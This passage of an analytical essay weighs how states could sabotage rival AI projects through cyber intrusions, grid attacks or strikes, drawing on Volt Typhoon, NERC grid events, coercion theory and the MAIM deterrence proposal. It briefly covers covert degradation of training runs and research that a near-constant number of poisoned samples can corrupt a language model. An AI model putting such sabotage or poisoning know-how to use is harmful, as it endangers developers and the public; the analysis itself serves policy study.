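The AI developer could resume work sooner by loading its last checkpoint at another site, if it had enough suitable chips there and was willing to displace other work. It might also bring in generators, use a second grid connection or buy a transformer meant for someone else. Tuddenham reports that Yury Dvorkin, who led a Johns Hopkins University study of the shortage, expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the most. A large AI company could outbid nearly any small utility, so the town next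 to the data center might wait longer for power than the data center.

This kind of damage is also hard to cause through a computer. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, proved that code can break machines. But there seems to be no public record of a cyberattack destroying a large power transformer, and transformers have protective devices to prevent such damage. A government that found an intruder in a substation would still have to consider that the intruder might destroy a transformer, because the consequences would last so long.

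### Quiet degradation of training

An intruder might also leave the data center running but degrade its work. If a 90-day run went 5 percent slower throughout, it would take almost five extra days, a longer delay than the one-day blackout would cause.

Errors in the model itself could waste more training time. If something began to corrupt the 90-day run on day 30 and the engineers found out on day 80, they would have to go back to the day-30 checkpoint and repeat 50 days of work, or 56 percent of the run. If they had deleted their older checkpoints, they would have to start over.

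Most evidence on how feasible this is comes from research on training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes findings that corrupting a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set is. Bigger models would then be no safer than small ones. But poisoned data can reach a model without a break-in at a data center, so the research provides little evidence of what an intruder in a cooling system or a power network could do. Clancy and Naugle leave data poisoning out of their model of AI competition and suggest it for later work.

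Developers have some protection because they track a model's performance throughout training and already look for errors caused by faulty chips. Sabotage large enough to matter would probably show up in their tests, though perhaps only after weeks. It would also be a poor basis for a threat, since a state could not tell the victim about the interference if it wanted to keep it going.

### When data centers drop off the grid

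A data center can also harm the grid that supplies it. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects lines from surges, failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried several times to put it back into service, which caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data center load.

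NERC found that the data centers' own protective systems had switched them to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected any of the load. In the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations. Most of the load, about 1,260 megawatts, stayed off the grid for hours. Many of the sites had a control that counts voltage drops and, after several in quick succession, keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

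When that much demand vanishes, power plants suddenly produce more electricity than customers are using, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the rise was small enough for operators to handle. NERC warned that a future rise might be too large, because grid planners had always prepared for losing a large power plant but had given little thought to losing a large group of customers.

Another loss of similar size occurred in February 2025. NERC counted two losses above 1,000 megawatts that year and many above 100, according to the American Public Power Association.

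The largest such loss of data center load so far came on July 22, 2026, when one power line failed in Northern Virginia and about 3,800 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid. PJM, which runs the grid there and across much of the eastern United States, said the voltage rose when a first group of data centers disconnected, and the high voltage then caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's operators rebalanced the system within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

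Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames poor coordination. Savalia says each building's protection is sensible, but companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices now react to a disturbance in the same way.

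Regulators have spent 2026 trying to fix this. In May, NERC issued an alert requiring grid companies to take seven actions (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards, which would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections, passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

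NERC's first set of standards won't require data centers to stay connected through a brief disturbance. PJM expects that requirement to come in 2027. PJM (2026) has asked FERC to let it impose its own version from January 16, 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. Data centers disconnecting during brief disturbances will therefore probably remain a problem until at least 2028 in PJM's region, which has the most data centers.

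These events suggest that backup power works. Savalia describes the typical building as continuing to compute while it switches to backup, so a brief cut in grid power is a weak threat. But the events also suggest that an attack on many data centers at once could disturb the power supply of everyone nearby. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of data centers and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. A government that meant to hit only its rival's AI companies might end up cutting power to homes and hospitals, and the rival would be unlikely to treat that as a limited attack.

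### How much delay destruction would buy

An attacker could also destroy the chips, in practice with bombs or drones. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 caused regional outages, according to Help Net Security. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible military targets in the region.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, a quantitative model from 2026, estimates how long such destruction would delay a country from reaching superintelligence. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the number of calculations a country can do with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as many calculations for the same result, effective compute doubles. The model uses a set level of effective compute to represent superintelligence and forecasts when each country will reach it. It then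 removes the chips an attack would destroy and calculates how much later the country would reach that level.

The result is a delay of roughly one to five years, depending on what the attacker hits and when:

- Destroying existing data centers once does surprisingly little, even if the attacker destroys 90 percent of a country's computing capacity. The forecast has so many new chips arriving each year that they soon make up for the loss.
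- Destroying the factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early on, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, when governments have the least reason to believe that superintelligence is coming.
- The longest delays require the attacker to keep going and destroy 90 percent of all new capacity every month.

In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model buys more than three years.

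The defender can also recover much of the lost time by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of them to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading company ends up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

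These figures rest on assumptions that favor the defender. The model assumes that pooling happens in the same month as the attack, although a real government would need time to take over private chips and get scattered sites working on one project. It also assumes that the defender keeps paying for new data centers at the planned rate, although investors might be reluctant to fund them after a bombing. Slower pooling or less investment would make the delay longer. On the other hand, the model assumes that the attacker hits every target, which would require successful strikes on dozens of defended sites in a nuclear-armed country.

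A temporary cyber outage should delay AI development far less than destroying hardware would, because the chips survive. Once the power is back, the company has the same hardware, checkpoints and researchers, who could keep working on better algorithms during the outage. The delay can't be much longer than the outage plus the time needed to restart and repeat lost work. Even if an attacker shut down every AI data center in a country for a week, that country would lose a week and perhaps some days of recovery.

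An attacker would have to repeat the 24-hour outage about 358 times to delay the developer in the earlier example by a full year. Each attack would also show the defender where to look for the intruder, and Volt Typhoon needed years to build up its access. MAIM, which places covert sabotage below open attacks on its escalation ladder, would have to deter through something other than a single blackout.

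Cyber sabotage could approach the lower end of the one-to-five-year range only if it did lasting damage at many sites at once, for example to transformers that nobody could replace quickly. No state has publicly shown that it can do this.

### Known intrusions at data center operators

The most relevant public case involves Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data center companies, with more than 300 sites in 25 countries. Its clients include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia. Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (June 2025) reported that CISA believed the company "may have been compromised" by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies to spy on calls and messages.

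This evidence is thin. The claim about Digital Realty comes from one anonymous person, and the company did not answer Defense One's questions. US agencies also kept separate lists of victims that didn't match. Comcast, which the same article named as a likely victim, later said it had investigated and found no sign of Salt Typhoon, according to Claims Journal (2025). Such denials are also weak evidence, because one of Defense One's sources said that lawyers at two large telecom companies had told their security staff not to look for the group.

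Even if the hackers did get into Digital Realty, the reporting describes espionage. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global quoted in the article, said the added danger was that they could watch traffic between services inside the buildings, which might be less protected because it does not cross the open internet. The article does not mention power or cooling. Salt Typhoon is also a different group from Volt Typhoon, and its known activity is collecting information.

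Digital Realty rents out space, power and cooling to customers who mostly bring their own servers. Access to its office network would not let an intruder control those servers, and it might not lead to the building's equipment either. But an intruder who did reach that equipment could affect many customers at once, including some that guard their own networks very well. The case is some evidence that Chinese hackers can get into a data center operator, but almost none that they have prepared to shut one down.

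### American and Chinese exposure

The United States has far more to lose than China. Most of the world's leading AI systems run there, many of them at very large sites. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to figures from Clancy and Naugle reported by Help Net Security. In February, OpenAI's researchers estimated that the whole country had five million AI chips, so this site would hold nearly a tenth of them, although the two counts may not use the same unit. Losing such a site would hurt an American company, but it would have a better chance than a Chinese company of finding spare chips elsewhere.

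China has less computing power than the United States, and its chips are harder to replace. The delay model starts from an estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and assumes tighter export controls will cut this to 9 percent. Much of that capacity comes from Nvidia chips that China imported or smuggled in. A Chinese developer whose chips were destroyed might therefore wait much longer for new ones than an American developer would. Beijing could probably order its companies to pool their chips faster than Washington could, which would offset some of this disadvantage.

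The position is roughly reversed for electrical equipment. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated that imports would make up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025. Only one American mill makes the special steel that large transformers need. The Johns Hopkins study projects that the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25 percent short if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. A conflict with China could easily cause such a disruption. China has a large transformer industry, so it could probably repair a damaged grid sooner than the United States could.

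In the delay model, open attack would also suit China less well than it would suit the United States. China would have to destroy many more targets, much farther from its own forces, and an attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also cut off chips that Chinese developers use. Hidden cyber access does not depend on distance in the same way, so compared with open attack, it may appeal more to Beijing than to Washington, even if it could cause only a short outage.

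Any comparison between the United States and China is lopsided because much more is public about the American side, and American exposure may look worse partly for that reason. US agencies publish advisories about intrusions, and PJM publishes when a line failed. China releases little comparable information about its data centers or the grid that feeds them, and the United States does not disclose what access it holds there.

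## How hidden access becomes a threat

A government can hold access to a rival's power grid for years without influencing the rival, because a threat works only on someone who takes it into account. Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion in "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the victim wants. Coercion relies on harm that the victim can still avoid, so it works best when the threatening side never has to inflict the harm.

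For hidden access to work as a threat, the target has to know about the threat and believe it. The target also has to know what the other side wants and expect that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling points out that the prospect of certain death may stun people but gives them no reason to obey.

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) asks whether cyber operations can meet the requirements for coercion. Passchier (2020), in a Dutch military journal, lists the paper's principles as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Under the first principle, the harm has to be worse for the target than giving in. A one-day blackout that sets an AI training run back by a few percent would fail that test for almost any demand a government cared about.

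None of this matters if China wants the access only to slow American forces in a war. Shutting down a port in Guam would delay ships whether or not anyone in Washington understood why. Schelling adds that the same act can coerce some people and only inconvenience others. German bombs in 1940 might have frightened Londoners into fleeing, but Churchill saw them as reducing efficiency and no reason to give in. A blackout in a small American town would likewise scare its residents far more than it would the president.

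### Why showing the access can destroy it

Nuclear weapons make good threats partly because their owners can display them without making them much easier to stop. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let foreign satellites watch its missile bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that cyber operations are nearly the opposite because they depend on the victim's ignorance. A threat specific enough to be convincing also shows the victim what to fix. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches made it useless within weeks of its discovery.

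An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a threat against a particular dam's flood gates. The operator would strengthen the controls or disconnect them from the internet, which would remove the threat. Similarly, if Beijing had threatened Littleton's electricity in the spring of 2023, the utility would have learned about its intruders months earlier.

Gartzke and Lindsay compare this with Japan's position before it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan could not warn the United States of what the attack would do, because the US Navy would then have dispersed its fleet.

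A vague threat doesn't reveal the access behind it, but a government with no access could make the same threat, so the target has little reason to believe it. Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. A reputation for skilled hacking may make rivals more cautious in general, and they think the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks probably helped the United States in this way. A threat may also remain credible for a while after the access is disclosed if that access is very hard to remove, such as an implant in hardware that is difficult to reach. They still conclude that states generally do better to use cyber operations than to threaten them.

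Access like Volt Typhoon's might survive disclosure better than most, because it relied on stolen passwords, which a software patch does not invalidate. Beijing could prove it had been inside a utility's network by producing a stolen map of the grid, without showing how it got in. But the map would prove only past access, and the utility would start searching for intruders the same day.

### How many footholds survive a search

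The number of separate footholds also matters. Suppose a defender learns of a campaign and searches every network, and each foothold has a 0.2 probability of surviving the search, whatever happens to the others. The defender then finds any given foothold with probability 0.8, and finds all of *n* footholds with probability 0.8ⁿ. The probability that at least one survives is therefore

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 1 − 0.11, or 0.89, for ten footholds and 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, for two. The 0.2 is an illustration, since there seem to be no public figures on how often such searches fail.

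An attacker with access to ten utilities would thus be much more likely to keep some of it after being discovered than one with access at two points in a single AI data center. The actual difference may be larger, because a large AI company can probably search its network better than a small utility can.

However, one surviving foothold may not be much of a threat. If the intruder needs to black out three utilities at once, the probability that at least three of the ten footholds survive is only 0.32. Location also matters, because a foothold at a utility three states away doesn't help a government stop one particular data center. Broad access is therefore more useful for threatening to punish a whole country than for threatening a single AI project.

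The calculation also assumes that the footholds survive or fail independently, which they may not. If all ten depend on the same flaw in the same product, a defender who finds the flaw can close all of them, and the probability that any survive falls to 0.2. If five depend on one flaw and five on another, the probability is 0.36, the same as for two independent footholds.

The table gives the probability that at least one foothold survives under different assumptions.

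| Assumption | Ten footholds | Two footholds |
|---|---|---|
| One search, footholds independent | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Two independent searches | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| One search, even chance that all footholds share a flaw | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| One search, all footholds share a flaw | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Volt Typhoon's footholds probably fall somewhere between fully independent and all reliant on a single shared flaw. The zero-days it used were in products that many organizations run, so one patch could close many ways in. The passwords it stole afterward differ from one utility to the next, so footholds that rely on them are more independent. But every utility that followed the February 2024 advisory looked for the same signs, so an intruder who avoided those signs in one network probably avoided them in others.

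A defender can't be sure that a search has found every foothold. If a search catches 80 percent of footholds and finds eight, about two probably remain. In practice, the defender knows neither the catch rate nor the original number, so some fear can remain even after a thorough cleanup. The intruder knows more, because it can check which of its logins still work, but it can't share that knowledge without revealing the logins.

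### Demands and relief

Even a target that believes the access exists may not know what the other side wants. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed cyber operations by China, Iran, North Korea and others for the research organization RAND. They found that the threat, the party behind it and the desired change in behavior were often unclear, though this did not seem to stop countries from attempting coercion. Hodgson and colleagues also judged that Chinese operations were mainly espionage, perhaps with coercion as a secondary aim, but they wrote before the public knew about Volt Typhoon.

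A government that denies having access to American utilities can't openly demand anything in return for leaving them alone.

Convincing the target that giving in will help is harder still. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that targets often defy credible threats because they expect to suffer either way. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the book links to North Korea, locked files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had no assurance that paying would get their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid, or just over 0.1 percent. The book also explains Pearl Harbor differently than Gartzke and Lindsay do. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and answered Japanese concessions with new demands, so Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did.

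A promise to give up hidden access would be especially hard to believe. If China offered to leave American utilities in return for a concession on Taiwan, US agencies could not confirm that China had left, and it would still have strong reasons to spy. A promise not to use the access is easier to check, because using it would cause outages. Hidden access is therefore probably better suited to deterrence than to compellence. It might help persuade Washington to stay out of a war, but it is a poor way to make Washington change an existing policy.

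### The Geneva meeting

As far as is known, Beijing came closest to stating such a threat in December 2024, at a secret meeting in Geneva with officials of the outgoing Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal reported on the meeting the following April, citing unnamed sources.

The Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at US ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing American support for Taiwan, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of the Journal's article. The remarks startled the US officials, who were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame criminals or accuse them of imagining things. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* attributes the remarks to Chinese officials without naming a speaker.

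The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". A former US official told the newspaper that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. China's foreign ministry later called the report a distortion of facts, according to a headline from the Chinese newspaper Global Times that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

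The US side concluded that China had meant the Volt Typhoon intrusions to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, SecurityWeek reports. The two sides also discussed Salt Typhoon, the group that spied on American telephone companies, but spent more time on Volt Typhoon. The United States does spying similar to Salt Typhoon's but considers Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation.

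All three accounts rest on one newspaper article and its unnamed sources, so they don't corroborate one another. The US officials had been accusing China for a year and a half and may have been inclined to interpret the remarks as a confession. A Chinese diplomat could have brought up hacking and Taiwan together as a complaint, without meaning to accept responsibility. Still, the US officials knew their counterparts' usual denials well and noticed that these remarks were different.

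If the remarks were a threat, they were incomplete. The Americans already knew the access was real. But "support for Taiwan" covers arms sales, official visits, military training and a possible decision to fight, and no public account of the meeting specifies which of these China wanted to end. None mentions an offer to withdraw from American networks in return.

### Whether exposure did the signaling for Beijing

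By the time of the meeting, the US government had already publicized much of the threat by publishing advisories, announcing the disruption of hijacked routers and describing the danger to Congress. American officials had better reason to believe their own investigators' evidence than a Chinese boast. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, note that large-scale pre-positioning signals an intruder's presence once someone discovers it. They think it can also make the targeted country more anxious about how vulnerable its networks are.

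China may have wanted this effect. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, points to research finding that Chinese thinking on cyber deterrence includes a need to demonstrate capabilities, so that the other side believes China is able and willing to use them. Cary argues that Volt Typhoon's behavior fits this well (interview in Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024, *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary*).

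But the group tried hard not to demonstrate anything. It deleted log entries, hid behind hijacked routers and, after the first exposure, moved to relay chains that disappear within hours. An intruder who wanted the victim to notice would not have needed to do this. Cary also warns against reading too much strategy into such behavior. Hackers who enter a network and do nothing for months may only be waiting for another department to process their paperwork, though analysts tend to call it patience.

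A Lawfare article argues that Volt Typhoon is probably more than China's version of an American approach, which is to hold the other side's infrastructure at risk to influence what it does in a war. The scale of the intrusions suggests that China wanted more than influence, though the article acknowledges that influence may have been the only goal.

Beijing most likely wanted access that it could use in a war, and took what influence it could from the exposure afterward. But the exposure also weakened the threat, because utilities could now look for each foothold that US agencies had described. Only the footholds they failed to find remained a threat.

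### Whether the threat has worked

In December 2024, a year and a half after the intrusions became public, the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained that American support for Taiwan was growing. By China's own account, then, the access had not reduced that support.

Later changes in US policy would be weak evidence either way. A new administration with its own views on China, trade and alliances took office the month after the meeting, and outsiders could not easily tell whether fear of blackouts had influenced a decision. The result that presumably matters most to Beijing is an American decision to stay out of a war over Taiwan, which nobody can observe unless such a war begins.

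In their 2023 threat assessment, US intelligence analysts expected that if Beijing thought war was imminent, it would consider cyberattacks on American infrastructure, partly to cause panic and interfere with decisions. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, doubt that such attacks would keep the United States out of a war, because they think the attacks are as likely to rally the American public as to divide it. They add that China might try anyway, because it has few other ways to hit the US mainland.

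General research on cyber coercion gives Beijing little reason to expect it to succeed. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez 2018), a paper for Spain's Real Instituto Elcano, describes cyberspace as a new domain for coercion that offers attackers both advantages and obstacles. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who have spent years cataloguing cyber incidents between rival states, argue in a 2018 book with Benjamin Jensen that states use cyber operations mainly for limited coercion and to manage the risk of escalation, rather than for war. *Cyber Strategy*, Comment Central's review of the book, presents it as a challenge to the official consensus at a time when the US director of national intelligence was warning of a growing chance of a crippling attack on infrastructure.

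*Invisible Digital Front* (2017), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. In Ukraine, they produced no discernible change in battlefield behavior, and hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events. In Syria, the timing of cyber operations was unrelated to the fighting.

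These findings have limits as evidence about pre-positioned access:

- Researchers can count only operations that became public. A government that gave in to a private threat would have good reason to keep quiet, so cyber coercion may succeed more often than the public record suggests.
- Someone has to decide what each operation was for. As Hodgson and colleagues found, the demand is often unclear, and a researcher who infers an ambitious one will record a failure where the attacker may have been satisfied.
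- A concession may have other causes, such as sanctions or military pressure applied at the same time.
- Successful deterrence leaves nothing to count. If fear of a blackout kept a government from acting, no incident would appear in the data.

The last problem is the most serious here, because hidden access is better suited to deterrence, while the data mostly cover operations that states carried out. Kostyuk and Zhukov also measured attacks during wars, not threats made before them.

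Cyber threats have a poor record, but Lonergan and Poznansky point out that other forms of coercion also fail regularly. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria did not stop it from using chemical weapons. They still think cyber tools are worse than most, because the effects are usually small and reversible, and because announcing an attack beforehand can cause the attacker to lose access. They expect that any cyber threat that helps win a concession will do so as part of a larger package.

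Pre-positioned access alone is therefore unlikely to win concessions from a major power, but it could add to the worries of a leader who already has doubts about going to war.

### Whether the United States can deter Volt Typhoon

American officials face the reverse problem of getting China to stop. In 2024 a reporter asked David Frederick, the National Security Agency's assistant deputy director for China, how the United States planned to deter Volt Typhoon. "I don't have a good answer to that," he replied, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA's China specialist*.

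SentinelOne's *Volt Typhoon’s Winds Pick Up Speed* goes further and argues that nothing will deter the group. On this view, Chinese strategists see hacking as their best way to avoid defeat by a stronger military, because they expect attacks on civilian infrastructure to persuade Americans to stay out. They also have nuclear and space weapons to deter the United States, but hacking is cheaper and commits them to less.

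Cary explains why the usual methods of deterrence don't work. Deterrence by denial would require small water companies to hold off a military with tens of thousands of people assigned to the job, which Cary does not expect within a decade. Punishment has so far meant mostly public accusations and criminal charges. In leaked chats from iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, employees bragged about American indictments. Cary also compares the hackers' work to building missiles, because their job is to give Chinese leaders options and they will keep doing it whether or not anyone plans to use those options soon.

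*Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Lonergan, 2021) argues that threats of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy don't suit cyberspace and that denial is the better approach. Lonergan may be right in principle, but Littleton learned it had intruders only because the FBI called. There are thousands of utilities its size or smaller, and denial would have to work at most of them.

Hurel and Mott agree that cyber measures alone probably won't stop pre-positioning, because an intruder who loses one way in can look for another. They recommend "cumulative deterrence", in which governments combine diplomatic, economic, military and cyber responses over a long period and adapt them to each adversary. They admit that public condemnation can embolden the intruder, especially since international law does not clearly forbid pre-positioning. But they think repeated condemnation by many countries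 could eventually establish a more credible red line.

Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a report from the Stimson Center in Washington, put more weight on punishment. They want governments to state which actions they will not accept, agree on standards of proof, and jointly impose sanctions or other penalties on violators. They compare this to law enforcement, which never ends crime but has to continue anyway. They see the main obstacle as political, since governments avoid harsh penalties for intrusions partly to escape the same treatment for their own.

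Microsoft, which sells security products and is itself a frequent target, helped pay for both reports. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. However, neither report gives an example of a combined response that ended a campaign like Volt Typhoon. Evidence since 2023 supports Cary's view. The United States and its allies named the group, disrupted its routers and helped victims remove it from their networks, but the group was still breaking into new networks through the relay system that Lumen exposed in October 2026. Supporters of punishment could reply that nobody has tried severe penalties, such as major sanctions tied specifically to the intrusions.

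Such sanctions would face the same difficulty as a Chinese threat. Demanding that China leave American networks is compellence, and Washington would have no reliable way to tell whether China had complied and thus when to lift the sanctions. A violation would be much easier to see if Washington instead tried to deter China from using the access, although investigators might need time to prove who was responsible.

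Cary therefore recommends that the United States focus on deterring China from using its access. Cary thinks the most important question is when in a crisis Chinese leaders would decide to attack civilian infrastructure. Washington could still threaten consequences that matter to them if they planned to attack before any fighting, to keep the United States out. But if they waited until a war was under way, and perhaps going badly, most of those consequences would already have happened.

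In *Neutering China's Volt Typhoon*, Uren (2024) suggests asking whether disrupting the group could deter China's military, and thinks that how to deter the group itself is the wrong question. If Chinese leaders are counting on blackouts to keep the United States out of a war, they might be less willing to start one when they can't be sure the access still works. Disruption could help even if the defender didn't find every foothold. In the earlier example, a search that left an 89 percent chance of at least one foothold surviving would leave only a 32 percent chance of at least three surviving.

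Making the targets less dependent on vulnerable utilities would have a similar effect. Cary mentions efforts to buy small nuclear reactors for US military bases so they can operate without the local grid. An AI company that could run its data center on its own power for weeks would have less to fear from an intruder at the local utility, unless the intruder had also reached the company's generators.

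## Would the threat of sabotage restrain a race to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep countries from racing to superintelligence. Its proposal, MAIM, is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

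### What MAIM proposes

Suppose the United States were about to build superintelligence. Leaders in Beijing would fear that Washington might use it to develop weapons far better than China's, perhaps good enough to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. They would also fear that Washington might lose control of the system, which could then endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival in this position to sabotage the project before it is finished. If American leaders expect sabotage, they may decide not to try. The same reasoning applies if China is ahead.

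Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a US promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not make a rival such as Russia feel safe. They see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until no one could catch up.

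A government that wanted to stop such a project would climb an escalation ladder, beginning with espionage to learn what the rival was building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. At the top of the ladder are broader hostilities, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough, as David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

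Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff is already the default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, more cautiously predicts that it will "become the default regime". But a project can be vulnerable without anyone holding back for that reason, and there appears to be no public case of a government or company slowing an AI project because it feared sabotage.

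### Why MAIM needs access in advance

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to expand their options for cyberattacks on AI projects that pose a threat, and a table in their paper lists "Prepare cyberattacks for AI datacenters". Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country's cyber command needs little justification to do this, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is its job even when the stakes are low.

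A government that waited for a recursion to begin before looking for a way into a data center might well run out of time. It could write attack software without breaking into anything, but to be confident that the software would work, it would need to know the data center's layout and have a way in. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months, whereas Volt Typhoon spent years getting into American utilities and renewing its access.

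The covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder therefore depend on pre-positioned access. Without it, a government that became alarmed late could only do nothing or use missiles. Yet MAIM's proponents do not treat planting access in peacetime as a separate problem, and they say little about how a country would react if it found the access years before anyone was close to superintelligence.

MAIM's threat is general, so a government could make it without revealing a particular foothold, though the rival might think it was bluffing.

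### What sabotage would have to achieve

A simple decision rule can show how much harm a threat has to promise. The rule is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a government has an AI project that is worth V if it succeeds. If the government halts the project, it is left with something worth R. Sabotage works with probability q. When it works, the project keeps a share d of its value after the delay, and the government suffers added damage C, such as ruined equipment. Going ahead is then worth

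(1 − q)V + q(dV − C)

on average. The government does better by going ahead than by halting unless

q(1 − d)V + qC > V − R

The left side is the expected loss from sabotage, and the right side is what the government gives up by halting. In the table, V is 100 and R is 40, so the right side is 60.

| Threat | q | d | C | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that may cause a delay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 12.5 | Go ahead |
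| The same delay, but certain | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 | 25 | Go ahead |
| Sabotage that nearly ends the project | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 85.5 | Halt |
| Possible delay plus severe punishment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 110 | 65 | Halt |

Even sabotage that is certain to happen doesn't stop the project if it causes only a modest delay. Shutting down a data center for a day would probably have even less effect than the delay in the table.

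If the attack can cause only such a delay and has an even chance of working, the added damage, C, must exceed 100, which is more than the whole project is worth. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without calculating a figure. He expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not stop them, so the threat would have to include attacks on other things the rival values. Adding those attacks would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

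A short delay could still be very damaging in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. If the first country to finish gained nearly everything, a seven-month delay could deprive the leader of most of the project's value, even if its data centers were soon running again. In that case d would be close to zero. This is probably the best reason to think sabotage might deter even if it can't destroy a project.

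But the leader can sabotage the other side too. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which players acting as the US and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other covertly. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. If the two delays are about equal, the leader stays ahead and has lost little. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and players in a game may take risks that real governments would not.

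The rule also treats a country as one decision-maker. In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions about AI, and they may consider their own lost revenue but not the risk of war. The government would have to make them take that risk into account.

### Whether halting is any better than being sabotaged

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country loses its AI program whether it halts voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

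The objection can reverse the result of the decision rule. In the table's third case, sabotage leaves the project with 10 percent of its value. If halting also left the government with only 10, it would lose 90 by halting. That is more than the expected loss of 85.5 from sabotage, so the government would now go ahead. It would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the project's full value and little to lose. The added damage would have to be more than 10, rather than the 5 assumed in the example, to make the government halt.

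Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a country that is determined to race:

- The country would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would leave less for research.
- It might avoid the methods that rivals have said would provoke them most, such as an intelligence recursion.
- If it carried on through several rounds of milder sabotage, other countries would know that it was dangerous and could justify stronger measures.

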